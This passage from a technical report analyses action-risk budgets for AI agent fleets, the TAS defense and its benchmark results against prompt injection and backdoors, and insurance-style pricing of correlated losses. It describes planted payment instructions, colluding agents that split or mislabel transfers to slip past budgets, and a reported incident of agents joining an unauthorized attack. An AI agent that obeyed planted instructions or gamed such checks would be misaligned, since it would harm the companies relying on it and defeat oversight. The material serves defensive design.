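If the average is below or equal to the remaining budget, the action goes ahead, and if the two are equal, the run then ends. If the average is higher, TAS rejects the action and asks the agent for another. After several failures, such as three, TAS gives a fixed safe reply and stops.

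The average is a *spectral risk measure*, which never gives a worse outcome less weight than a better one. Expected shortfall is the spectral measure that weights all outcomes in the tail equally and ignores the rest. As Majumdar and Pavone explain, every spectral measure is a mixture of expected shortfalls at different levels. TAS uses weights that rise exponentially, but the worst outcome counts only 5% more than the mildest of the 11, so in practice the measure is almost the same as expected shortfall.

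TAS sets how much of the budget each action uses, partly by fixed rules. It gives the action a base score from 0.5 to 12, multiplies that by factors for the type of operation, an outside recipient and personal data, and then adds as many as 2 points if the tool's name sounds risky. TAS combines this score with a language model's rating of the action. By the rules alone, emailing an outside address scores at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8, or 38.9, nearly twice the starting budget of 20.

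### What TAS achieved

Pan and colleagues compared TAS with eleven other defenses on three benchmarks, though the defenses they compared varied by attack. On Agent Security Bench, they tested malicious instructions in the user's prompt (direct injection) or in material the agent reads (indirect injection), and hidden triggers that change the agent's plans (backdoors). They averaged these results over four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

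| | No defense | Best other defense | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections that succeed | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Indirect injections that succeed | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| Backdoor attacks that succeed | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 61.8% | 62.2% | 63.6% |

TAS therefore blocked many more attacks without reducing task success, though nearly half the direct injections still worked. (The text of the paper gives larger reductions for the two kinds of injection than its own table supports.)

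TAS raised the average safety score on Agent-SafetyBench from 0.40 to 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the best other defense. On AgentDojo, it cut the share of successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9% and raised the share of tasks completed from 56.7% to 63.3%. GuardAgent, which uses a second agent as a guard, let through almost as few attacks on GPT-5.2 as TAS did, but GPT-5.2 completed only 50% of tasks with it, compared with 76% with TAS. TAS took 2.3 times as much computation as running the agent without a defense.

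The 36.7% false positive rate that Pan and colleagues report for TAS on AgentDojo is the share of tasks that the agent failed to complete. By the same measure, an agent with no defense has a false positive rate of 43.3%, although it blocks nothing. How often TAS blocks harmless actions is therefore unknown.

Tests that removed one part of TAS at a time are also hard to interpret. Without the spectral weights, direct injections succeeded against GPT-4o 67.5% of the time instead of 40.4%. But the weights are similar, and replacing them with equal ones would change the average of the 11 costs by less than 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest, so something else must have changed as well. Pan and colleagues also chose the budget and the 5% level using direct injection attacks, so the results for those attacks may somewhat overstate how well TAS works.

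### What the TAS budget leaves out

The budget of 20 has no known relation to money. Majumdar and Pavone argue that a robot's costs should be expressed in money, so that its risk corresponds to a deposit the owner could put up. The rules in TAS ignore the amount of a payment, so a $50 transfer and a $50,000 transfer get the same rule score. The evidence that TAS reduces extreme costs comes from the same scoring system it uses to choose actions. The benchmarks independently show fewer successful attacks, but not smaller losses.

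Two hundred samples are too few to reveal rare failures. If an agent makes a costly mistake once in 1,000 attempts, 200 samples have only an 18% chance of including one. Doubling the number of samples from 100 to 200 cut the success rate of direct injections against GPT-4o from 55% to 40%, so the estimates were far from stable at 100. The samples also differ only in what the model might produce, so they can't show whether an invoice is genuine.

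Each check covers only the harm from the next step, although the stated aim is to limit harm over the whole run. Even with perfect scores, a step could exceed the remaining budget almost 5% of the time. Over ten such steps, the chance that at least one exceeds it would be about 40%.

Looking one step ahead also makes dangerous combinations hard to catch. When the accounts-payable agent changes a supplier's bank details, TAS scores only the edit. It can stop the payment that follows only if the payment's score reflects the edit. Pan and colleagues say the language model uses the earlier steps in the run, but the prompt they print has no field for them. It does have an optional field for the attacker's goal, which a company would not know in advance. If the experiments used that field, TAS would probably do worse in practice than it did in them.

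## Many agents failing at the same time

A $50,000 cap on each action protects the company from one huge mistaken payment, but not from many smaller ones on the same day. Suppose an attacker plants a false payment instruction in a document that all 200 of the day's accounts-payable runs read, and 84% of the runs each send the attacker $50,000. The company loses 168 × $50,000, or $8.4 million, compared with about $54,000 on an average day. No action exceeds the cap and no run exceeds its one-in-10,000 budget of $50,000, so a ledger that covers one run at a time would let every payment through.

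The 84% comes from benchmark records that Mohammadi analyzed alongside the simulation of fifty purchasing agents. The simulation tests whether a single budget for the whole fleet can prevent this kind of loss.

### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

The simulated trading day has 1,000 time steps. Each agent buys for one product line, and a typical order is about $15,000. On an ordinary step, the whole fleet has a 2.5% chance of proposing a purchase, or about 24 proposals a day. Then a supplier's price alert makes buying attractive to every agent at once. For 50 steps, the fleet averages 2.5 proposals per step, or about 125 in total.

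The company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, for example by cancelling the order. The program counts each purchase's 95% value at risk, which is 52% of the purchase's value, against a budget equal to the company's tolerance of $250,000.

Each purchase has to fit three budgets: the agent's own, that of its workflow (a group of agents doing related work), and the company's. In a single operation, the program checks all three budgets and reserves the charge in each. It confirms the charge when the purchase goes through and releases it if the agent cancels. If the program can't identify the type of action, it uses the highest charge of any type that could match.

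This accounting is fast. Reserving and confirming budget across three ledgers took 2.6 microseconds, and one computer handled several hundred thousand of these operations per second. However, the test kept the ledgers in memory. A real system would also have to save every charge to disk and coordinate between computers so that two of them could not spend the same part of the budget.

### What the shared budget achieved

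Mohammadi kept the tolerance at $250,000 and varied the number of agents. The table shows the fleet's average exposure, meaning the loss left after recovery, as a multiple of that tolerance.

| Agents | Per-action checks only | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

Without a shared budget, exposure grows in proportion to the fleet.

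A circuit breaker, which halts the fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance, did worse than the shared budget. Exposure reached 1.03 times the tolerance when losses were observed immediately, and 2.2 times when they were observed 50 steps late, after the burst was over.

Mohammadi also simulated agents that worked together to move $1.5 million in small pieces. Per-action checks let all of it through, and exposure rose to 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let through $459,000 no matter how finely the agents split the money, because 52% of $459,000 is nearly the whole budget. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget cut that amount to $200,000.

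### What the budget costs in ordinary work

With a budget equal to the tolerance, every routine purchase before the price alert went through, but only 14% of the purchases during the burst did. Half that budget still allowed 93% of routine purchases. A budget of twice the tolerance allowed more purchases during the burst, but exposure exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of repetitions. Actual losses average 48% of the charges, so spending the doubled budget in full brings the average loss to 96% of the tolerance, and ordinary variation pushes some repetitions over it.

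The larger loss comes after the burst, when the fleet has spent the day's budget and routine purchases stop until the next refill. Frequent refills shorten the wait, but they also helped the attacker who paced its transfers and got 72% of them through. Adding a longer-term budget of 1.5 times the tolerance did not solve this, because it either stopped the fleet's work or had no effect.

Letting someone approve a limited number of extra purchases worked better. With up to 50 approvals per budget period, 93% of purchases after the burst went through, and exposure rose by $75,000. The program recorded these purchases in a separate account so the company could see how much extra risk it had accepted.

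A shared budget also lets one group of agents block another. When a faulty or malicious workflow used up the company's budget, an unrelated workflow completed 48% of its purchases. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the company's budget raised this to 89%. An attacker who can't steal money could still block legitimate work by reserving the budget it needs.

### When the charges are wrong

The shared budget kept losses within the tolerance because Mohammadi set the charges using the simulation's true recovery rates. Halving the charges made exposure exceed the tolerance in 32% of repetitions, nearly the same result as doubling the budget, since both allow the same purchases. When the charges were four times too high, the fleet could carry out only 5% of its proposed purchases by value. Overcharging is the safer mistake because the company soon notices that work has stopped, whereas undercharging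 doesn't show up in the ledger.

In a mix of refundable and final purchases, precise charges by type of action let the fleet carry out 1.8 times as much business as charging every purchase its full price. But they also give agents a reason to mislabel purchases. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, $1.0 million got through, and exposure exceeded the tolerance in 77% of repetitions. The program therefore has to determine the type from the tool and the payment system's records, not from the agent's description.

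The problem is harder when the event that makes agents act together also makes each action more harmful. For example, if many companies cancel orders at once, suppliers may refuse refunds. Mohammadi lowered the average recovery during the burst from 75% to 25%, which raised the average loss on a $10,000 purchase from $2,500 to $7,500, while the charge stayed at $5,200. Exposure exceeded the tolerance in 59% of repetitions, even though the charges never exceeded the budget.

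Losses outside the burst still average 48% of the charges, while those during the burst average 144%. On average, the total therefore exceeds the tolerance when burst purchases use more than 54% of the budget. In the simulation, these purchases used slightly more than half of it, which is why the budget failed more often than not.

Raising the charges when a burst begins works only if the program detects the burst almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, exposure still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of repetitions, and a delay of ten steps was as bad as no detection. The fleet proposes 25 purchases in ten steps. At the old charge of about $7,800 each, these would use $195,000 of the budget, leaving little of it by the time the charges rise.

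### What benchmark records show about real fleets

The simulation assumes that agents respond alike to a shared event. To test this, Mohammadi analyzed 38,452 recorded runs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In τ-bench, runs of the same task contained the same actions far more often than they would have if the task had not affected the agents' actions.

Mohammadi's comparison is weak evidence of shared failure because it counts agents doing the same job correctly as correlated behavior. Two agents that receive the same refund request, for example, should both issue the refund. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excess agreement between models can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions.

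The AgentDojo result is more relevant to this danger. Mohammadi compared runs in which agents had different user tasks but encountered the same planted instruction. Each of the 35 instructions had at least 20 runs. On average, agents took the same kind of external action in 84% of an instruction's runs, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%. The accounts-payable agents would lose $8.4 million at the average rate and $4.8 million at the lowest.

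The 84% doesn't measure how many agents obeyed the attacker, because the analysis sorted actions into six broad kinds, such as paying and sending. An agent that sent a message for its user could count the same as one that sent a message for the attacker. In the tests of TAS on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o succeeded 47.5% of the time. AgentDojo also plants the attacker's instruction where the agent will read it, so it can't show how many of a company's runs would encounter such an instruction, how often this would happen, or how much money each run would lose.

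Records of deployed fleets are scarce. In a July 2026 incident that Redwood Research investigated, about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the same unauthorized attack.

Tests of single agents can give a false sense of security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models with planted instructions. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose attacks on the accounts-payable agents succeed 0.5% of the time. If each attack fools one run in 200, the company loses $50,000 per attack. If instead one attack in 200 fools every run, the company usually loses nothing but occasionally loses $10 million. Both cases have the same success rate and average loss.

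### Why adding agents does not average out a shared event

When losses are independent, the average loss per run becomes more predictable as the number of runs grows. A common shock, meaning one event that causes many losses, limits this effect.

Suppose the shock occurs on a given day with probability h. Each of N runs loses an amount M with probability s on a day with the shock, and with probability r on any other day. Apart from the shock, the runs are independent. The variance of the average loss per run then has two parts. The first is the variation among runs on the same kind of day:

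M² × [h × s(1 − s) + (1 − h) × r(1 − r)] / N

The second is the variation between days with the shock and days without it:

M² × h(1 − h) × (s − r)²

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second does not contain N, so additional runs cannot bring the total below it. Busse, Dacorogna and Kratz (2013) derive this result for insurance policies in *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits*, and Xu and colleagues give the same limit for insured agents.

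For the accounts-payable agents, the formula works only because of the $50,000 cap. Without it, the variance is infinite to begin with.

With the cap, a loss reaches $50,000 about once every 18 days. These losses could be unrelated, or they could all come from a planted instruction that fools 84% of the runs about once every eight years. The table compares the two cases, counting only the losses that reach the cap.

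| | Unrelated losses | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | One every 18 days | 168 in one day, every eight years |
| Average loss per day | $2,830 | $2,830 |
| Standard deviation of the average loss per run, 200 runs a day | $59 | $771 |
| The same, 10,000 runs a day | $8 | $771 |
| Value at risk for one day at 99%, 200 runs | $50,000 | $0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of days, 200 runs | $58,000 | $283,000 |

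Data on single actions can't distinguish the two cases. Even several years of daily totals might not, because the shared event might not have happened yet.

Value at risk moves in the wrong direction because the shared event is too rare to affect the 99% level. Busse and colleagues found the same weakness in a portfolio of 10,000 policies. Adding a crisis with a 0.1% chance raised the charge for risk about ninefold under expected shortfall, but slightly lowered it under value at risk.

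Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that expected shortfall has a similar floor. In their simulation, covering one agent's losses 99% of the time costs $2,245. The cost per agent falls to $153 in a fleet of 256 independent agents, but only to $782 if the agents share a model. These amounts depend on invented parameters, including how closely the agents' failures are related.

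Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot lower the floor for irreversible harm and that only preventing the actions or removing the shared exposure can. This follows largely from their assumption that monitoring acts after the harm. A shared budget acts before the harm, so it can stop total harm from growing with the number of agents, provided the amount it deducts for each action reflects the shared cause of failure.

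### Comparing the remedies

The table applies five remedies to the planted instruction that would otherwise cost the company $8.4 million.

| Remedy | Loss | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Group budget, with each action charged its average loss | $8.4 million | Independent losses, which these are not |
| Daily limit of $500,000 on payments to new or recently changed bank accounts | $500,000 | The attacker using such an account |
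| Daily limit of $500,000 on all payments | $500,000 | The company being able to postpone most payments |
| Batches of 20 runs, with a check after each batch | $840,000 | The check finding the fraud |
| Two models, each used for half the runs | $4.2 million to $8.4 million | How well the instruction works on both models |

A group budget does little if it only adds up charges meant for independent actions. If each action is charged its average loss of $2.72, the 168 fraudulent payments use only $457 of the budget. If each is charged its value at risk of $4,640 instead, an ordinary day's 20,000 actions would need a budget of $93 million, and the fraudulent payments would use less than 1% of it.

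The second remedy in the table sets a separate limit for each **correlation class**, a group of actions that one event could make harmful together. A payment may belong to several classes, such as payments based on the same supplier table and payments made by the same model version, and must fit within the limit for each. This doesn't affect most work, because payments to long-established accounts don't count toward the limit on new ones. But someone has to think of each class in advance. For example, a limit on new accounts wouldn't stop a fault that paid every established supplier twice.

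A company can use records of past incidents to decide which agents belong together. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) describes a model in which shared events occur at a rate λ and reach two groups with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The covariance between the groups' numbers of incidents is

λ × p₁ × p₂.

If errors in the supplier table occur twice a year and each has an 80% chance of affecting each of two payment teams, the covariance between the teams is 1.28. The covariance between one of those teams and a team that uses the table only 10% of the time is 0.16, so there is much less reason to put them in the same class.

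Within a class, the charge for each action should rise with the exposure already in that class. For example, the $5,000 invoices are either all genuine or, with 1% probability, all fraudulent. Under the entropic measure with γ at 1/10,000, the charge is $65 for the first invoice and about $2,690 for the tenth. A $1,000 budget therefore allows four invoices, with a possible loss of $20,000. If the program charged $65 for every invoice, the same budget would allow fifteen, with a possible loss of $75,000.

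Mohammadi suggests that the people who set up a workflow could declare its correlation classes, or that the program could infer them from a burst of similar proposals. The repricing experiment showed that the program would have to infer them within a few steps of the burst. Mohammadi regards charges that account for dependence as the main unsolved problem.

A worst-case charge counts the full amount of every payment against the budget. This works without knowing how losses are related, as long as a payment can't lose more than it transfers. It suits rare, irreversible actions, but the accounts-payable agents' job is to make payments, and a $500,000 limit across all of them could stop work after ten large invoices.

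**Staggered execution.** Running agents in batches limits how many can act before someone discovers a problem. The loss is roughly

share of runs affected × runs started before discovery × loss per run.

Batches of 20 reduce the loss to a tenth only if the company can recognize the fraud between batches. If it learns of the fraud when an unpaid supplier complains a month later, spreading the runs over a day does not reduce the loss. Staggering could also give a program more time to raise its charges. If Mohammadi's purchasing fleet could propose only one purchase every two steps, five purchases would go through at the old charge during a ten-step delay, instead of 25. The simulation did not test this, and some purchases would lose their value if they had to wait.

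Agents that exchange messages also need separation, because one misled agent can mislead others. Nagaraj and Lee model this as an epidemic. If each misled agent misleads fewer than one other on average, the outbreak stays small. If each misleads two on average, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into four groups that cannot communicate limits an outbreak to about 20%, but only if it starts in only one group. A misleading document that every group reads would start outbreaks in all four.

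### How much different models help

Using several models only partly protects against a single attack, because an attack that fools one model often fools others. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that when a planted instruction misled GPT-5, it misled other models 82.5% of the time on average. For instructions that misled DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, the rate was 39.1%. If half the accounts-payable runs used a second model, the loss would fall from $8.4 million to about $7.7 million at the first rate or $5.8 million at the second.

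Adding a second model can also raise the average loss. If the company moved half its runs from the most robust model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition to the least robust, the average attack success rate would rise from 0.5% to 4.5%. Fewer runs would fail together, but many more attacks would succeed.

Models also make similar mistakes without an attacker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because the study measured each error against the same outcome, so when an event surprises everyone, even independent forecasters err in the same direction.

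In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) used a measure that avoids some of this problem. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining behavior was so correlated across models that averaging over any number of them could remove only about half of a single model's variance. More capable models were more alike, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more similar errors among models from the same company, as well as among larger models. Ross and colleagues had only 21 pairs, all formed from the same seven models, so their result is weak evidence that the provider doesn't matter.

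Choosing models by how differently they behave may work better than choosing them by provider. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well the answers of 38 models compress together, which indicates how much structure they share. They then had groups of five dissimilar models vote on exam-style questions. These groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. The improvement is modest, and they did not test agents that use tools.

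Different models offer little protection against false information that they all receive. Ross and colleagues divide the variance of the models' remaining behavior into a part shared within a model family, σ_a², a part shared by all models, σ_p², and a part unique to each agent. For a large fleet divided equally among F families, their model implies a floor of

σ_a²/F + σ_p².

Adding families reduces only the first term. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues gave agents commentary falsely claiming that the asset was overvalued. When these agents made up the whole market, the gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders. The effect appeared with all three models they tested. With accurate information, the same models kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did.

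For the accounts-payable agents, the supplier table is this kind of shared information. If it were corrupted, every model that relied on it would pay the wrong account, so the company needs a separate record of bank details to check payments against.

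## How insurers price and limit correlated losses

If an insurer's customers run agents that rely on the same models, one fault can lead to hundreds of claims at once. A company that runs many agents has the same problem. Insurers have charged for this kind of risk for decades in property insurance, where one hurricane can damage thousands of houses.

### What a premium pays for

A premium has three parts:

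premium = expected loss + expenses + (cost of capital × capital)

The expected loss is the average claim. Expenses include sales, administration and handling claims. Capital is money that the insurer's owners put up to pay claims in years when premiums aren't enough. The cost of capital is the return the owners want on that money, since they could invest it elsewhere.

Correlation leaves the expected loss unchanged. It raises the premium through the third part, because an insurer whose claims arrive together needs more capital.

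Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. It holds enough capital to pay all claims in 99.5% of years, the standard for insurers in the European Union, and its cost of capital is 10%. The table compares independent claims with claims that have a shared cause. With a shared cause, half the policies have claims in 1% of years, and claims are rarer in other years, so the expected total is still $10 million.

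| | Independent claims | 1% chance that half the policies claim |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per policy | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total claims at the 99.5% level | $19 million | $500 million |
| Capital needed above the expected loss | $9 million | $490 million |
| Yearly charge for capital, per policy | $900 | $49,000 |

The shared cause makes the capital charge 54 times as high, bringing it to nearly five times the expected loss. Increasing the number of policies to 10,000 lowers the charge to below $300 if claims are independent, but leaves it at $49,000 if half of them can still arrive together.

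These figures depend on the bad year coming more than once in 200 years, the cutoff at the 99.5% level. If it came once in 250 years instead of once in 100, and the average stayed the same, the required capital would be only about $8 million, less than for independent claims. The expected shortfall in the worst 0.5% of years would still be about $404 million.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which came out in July 2026, proposes a pricing formula for agents that handles correlation differently:

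premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is how often one occurs per unit of use, and exposure is how much the customer uses the agent. The next two factors adjust for the agent's design and the industry it works in. The accumulation factor accounts for claims that could arrive together. In the example with 1,000 policies, ignoring expenses and profit, this factor would be 1.09 for independent claims and 5.9 for claims with a shared cause.

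*Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes a factor for correlated losses in its pricing formula but gives no method for calculating it, and acknowledges that it is the most uncertain part of the price. The paper suggests estimating the probability of failure from tests of how often an agent fails in normal use, and the severity from deliberate attempts to make it fail badly. Both kinds of test usually examine one customer's system at a time, so neither can show how many customers would fail together.

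### Charging the policies that cause the bad years

Charging every customer $49,000 would be unfair if only some of them could claim together. Suppose 500 policies cover companies that all use one AI model and claim only when it fails, which has a 1% chance each year. The other 500 policies have unrelated claims, each also with a 1% chance per year. The insurer now sets its capital by expected shortfall in the worst 1% of years, which are the years when the model fails.

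| | 500 policies that rely on the model | 500 unrelated policies |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per policy | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Average loss per policy in the worst 1% of years | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Capital needed per policy | $990,000 | $0 |
| Yearly charge for capital, per policy | $99,000 | $0 |

The second row contains each policy's contribution to the insurer's tail:

contribution = average loss on this policy, given that the insurer's total loss is among the worst 1%

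The contributions add up to the insurer's expected shortfall, here $505 million, because the total loss is the sum of the losses on the policies.

Actuaries call this *Euler allocation*, after the mathematician Leonhard Euler. His theorem applies to any risk measure that doubles when every policy doubles in size. For such a measure,

total risk = sum over policies of (size of policy × rate at which total risk rises as that policy grows).

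Mango's insurer charged each customer as if their whole policy were the last to be added, so the charges did not add up to the right total. Euler allocation prices only the last small slice of each policy and applies that rate to the rest, so the order in which customers join doesn't matter.

Getting the allocation wrong can ruin the insurer's business. If it charged all 1,000 customers the average of $49,500, those with unrelated risks could buy a far cheaper policy elsewhere. The insurer would be left with the 500 customers that rely on the model, each paying half of what it needs to charge them.

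A policy's contribution also depends on the insurer's other policies. An insurer with no customers using that model could charge the first one much less. The charge rises as more such customers join, as it did for the tenth invoice from a single supplier.

### Estimating what could fail together

To allocate capital this way, an insurer has to estimate its losses in the worst years it could face. Most such years have never occurred, so it models scenarios. For each one, it defines an event, works out which customers the event would affect, estimates each customer's loss and adds up what it would have to pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that AI scenarios also include the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years and the capital those losses would use up, as cyber insurance scenarios already do.

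Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the market for access to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which agents run. If they had equal shares, one provider's failure could affect about 27% of customers. The insurer with 1,000 policies of $1 million each would then lose at most $267 million. But market share is only a rough guide to how many customers would be affected. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the 80% as a share of deployments in one place and a share of the market in another, and an insurer's own customers may be more or less concentrated than either.

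The loss could be smaller because each provider runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and because most developers keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps during an outage, but not if the first model has already sent money to the wrong account.

Other events could affect agents from several providers at once, such as a failure at one of the three companies that supply about 60% of the cloud computing agents use. A flaw in a popular application can affect all its customers, and researchers have found one that exposed customer data through every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. A court ruling that made companies liable for a new kind of harm could increase claims from thousands of customers, whatever model they used. Agents from different companies could also trigger harmful reactions in one another, as trading programs have done in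 sudden market crashes. None of these events has yet caused a catastrophic AI loss, so insurers have to estimate their probabilities largely by judgment.

Estimates of losses from cyber disasters vary widely. Henderson and colleagues cite earlier scenarios with losses ranging from 0.2% to 2% of gross domestic product, and a later study that applied one method to six scenarios and got between $0.7 billion and $35 billion. They extrapolate a loss of $100 billion to $250 billion for an event they expect about once in 206 years, which they consider manageable compared with other kinds of insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, however, predicts that private insurers will offer virtually no cover for AI catastrophes above $50 billion. These views may differ partly because Henderson and colleagues estimate the whole economic loss, and insurers would pay only some of it.

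Insurers also lack data on how many deployed agents depend on the same providers, tools and data sources. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, nobody tracks this systematically. A company can track these dependencies more easily for its own agents, because it controls them and can read their logs.

### Limits and the question of what counts as one loss

An *aggregate limit* is the most an insurer will pay under a policy in a year, however many losses there are. It applies in addition to the limit on each loss. If each of 1,000 policies has an aggregate limit of $1 million, the insurer can't owe more than $1 billion in a year, even if its estimates of correlation are wrong.

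When one cause produces many losses, the amount the insurer owes can depend on whether they count as one loss. For example, the planted instruction made 168 accounts-payable runs each send $50,000 to an attacker. Suppose the company's policy has the same deductible and limit per loss as before.

| Terms for each loss | Insurer pays if there are 168 losses | Insurer pays if there is one loss |
|---|---|---|
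| $5,000 deductible, $45,000 limit | $7.56 million | $45,000 |
| $100,000 deductible, $10 million limit | $0 | $8.3 million |

With a small deductible and a low limit, the company wants 168 losses. With a large deductible and a high limit, it wants one.

Policies use *aggregation clauses* to define when related losses count as one. The clauses are often hard to apply. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Courts usually look at how close together losses were in time and place, which is little help when one bad dataset causes errors by agents in many companies over several months. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that AI policies state which shared causes make several losses count as one. A company that defines correlation classes for its agents must make the same decision but can revise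 it without going to court.

### Exclusions

Insurers use exclusions to avoid covering events that could affect too many customers at once, such as war. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying AI model, because these losses are the most likely to be shared across customers and no single customer can prevent them.

Such an exclusion is hard to apply. If an agent pays a false invoice, the fault may lie in the model, in the customer's instructions to it or in the data it retrieved. To find out, an investigator might have to rerun the inputs through the model without the customer's software and then check every other part of the system, which is possible only if the customer kept detailed logs. Without them, the insurer faces a dispute over each claim instead of uncertainty about how many claims there will be.

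The exclusion would also leave the customer uninsured against the failure it can least control. A company buying insurance against its agents' mistakes should therefore check whether the policy covers mistakes that originate in the model.

### Passing the worst losses on

Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. Suppose the insurer with the correlated claims buys cover for the part of its yearly claims between $50 million and $500 million. In the bad year, the reinsurer pays $450 million, and the capital the insurer needs falls from $490 million to about $45 million.

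The reinsurer now bears most of the risk, but it can hold much less capital against that risk if it also covers unrelated events, such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. Suppose it has 20 unrelated contracts, each with a 1% chance of paying $450 million. Three or more pay out in only about one year in 1,000, so $900 million is enough at the 99.5% level. Subtracting the expected payments leaves about $40 million of capital per contract. Together, the insurer and the reinsurer hold about $85 million for these policies, and the charge for capital falls from $49,000 to about $8,500 per policy.

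This saving depends on the contracts being unrelated. If all 20 contracts covered insurers whose customers used the same AI model, all 20 could require payment in the same year, and the reinsurer would need $9 billion. Cyber insurers already pass an unusually large share of their risk to reinsurers, which Henderson and colleagues take as a sign that they are uncomfortable keeping it. If AI insurers do the same, the correlated losses will fall on a small number of reinsurers.

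A *catastrophe bond* passes an insurer's losses from a specified catastrophe to investors. The investors put their money into a trust and receive high interest. If the catastrophe happens, the insurer uses the money to pay claims, and the investors lose some or all of it. Because the money is already in the trust, the insurer doesn't risk the investors failing to pay. However, tying up the full amount is expensive, and these bonds make up only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Someone also has to estimate the risk first, which still requires an accumulation model.

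The state may be the last insurer for the very largest losses. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a similar structure for AI catastrophes. It points out that after September 11, insurers quickly excluded terrorism from their policies, which grounded aircraft and halted large construction projects until the government stepped in.

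State support can weaken the incentive to prevent losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the later US terrorism insurance program a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it encouraged less careful behavior. The nuclear scheme, by contrast, has earned the government a modest net income, and its second layer gives every plant operator a reason to care about safety at other plants.

### What carries over to an agent budget

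Several of these methods have a close analogue in an agent budget, but the ones that move money to or from outsiders do not.

| Insurer's method | Analogue for a company's agents |
|---|---|
| Charge for capital | Higher charges for actions that could go wrong together |
| Euler allocation | Each run's average loss on the fleet's worst days |
| Catastrophe scenarios | Simulated attacks and corrupted data, used to define correlation classes |
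| Aggregate limit | A budget for a group of agents |
| Exclusion | An action the agent may not take |
| Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds | None in the ledger, though insurance can raise the company's tolerance |
| State backstop | None |

An aggregate limit or exclusion in an insurance policy only leaves the customer to bear the loss, while its equivalent in an agent's action budget stops the action.

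Euler allocation is more useful for dividing costs than for stopping agents. For the accounts-payable agents facing one shared attack about every eight years, the average loss is $14 per run, and the average over the worst 1% of days is $1,415 per run, counting only losses that reach the cap. The second figure is a fairer basis for charging departments that use the agents. But 200 runs at $1,415 use $283,000 of budget both on an ordinary day and on the day of the attack, when the company loses $8.4 million.

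### When pooling makes every member worse off

Insurance normally works by spreading the losses of a few people across many. Chen and colleagues prove in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that sharing losses instead increases each participant's risk when the losses are independent and follow a power law with an infinite average.

Suppose each company's loss is at least $1 million and has a 1/x chance of exceeding x million dollars. The tail index is 1, so the expected loss is infinite. On its own, each company has a 10% chance of losing more than $10 million.

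Now the companies agree to split their total loss equally. Each pays more than $10 million if the total exceeds $20 million. That is certain if either loss exceeds $19 million, because the other is at least $1 million. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 1/19)² = 10.2%,

which is already more than 10%. Two medium-sized losses, such as $12 million and $9 million, can also exceed $20 million together, and including them raises the chance to 11.5%. The same argument works for any amount x above 1, because

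1 − (1 − 1/(2x − 1))² > 1/x.

Adding members one at a time extends the result to larger pools. The result also holds for tail indexes below 1, because a loss with such an index is an index-1 loss raised to a power greater than 1, and the average of index-1 losses raised to that power is never less than their average raised to the same power.

Joining the pool therefore makes a company more likely to run out of capital, however much it holds. Chen and colleagues note that the standard theory of risk aversion can't rank joining against staying out, because the expected harm is infinite either way, so the result doesn't mean that every cautious person would refuse to join.

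Pooling can raise a company's chance of exceeding every possible loss amount only if the average loss is infinite. If the average is finite, pooling leaves the company's expected loss unchanged, but a higher chance of exceeding every amount would increase it.

*Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) shows that sharing independent losses always raises the chance of exceeding small amounts. In the extreme case, where the average loss is infinite, sharing raises the chance of exceeding every amount. With a tail index of 1.5, where the average is finite, pooling two of these losses raises each company's chance of paying more than $2 million from 35% to 43%, but lowers its chance of paying more than $10 million from 3.2% to 2.7%.

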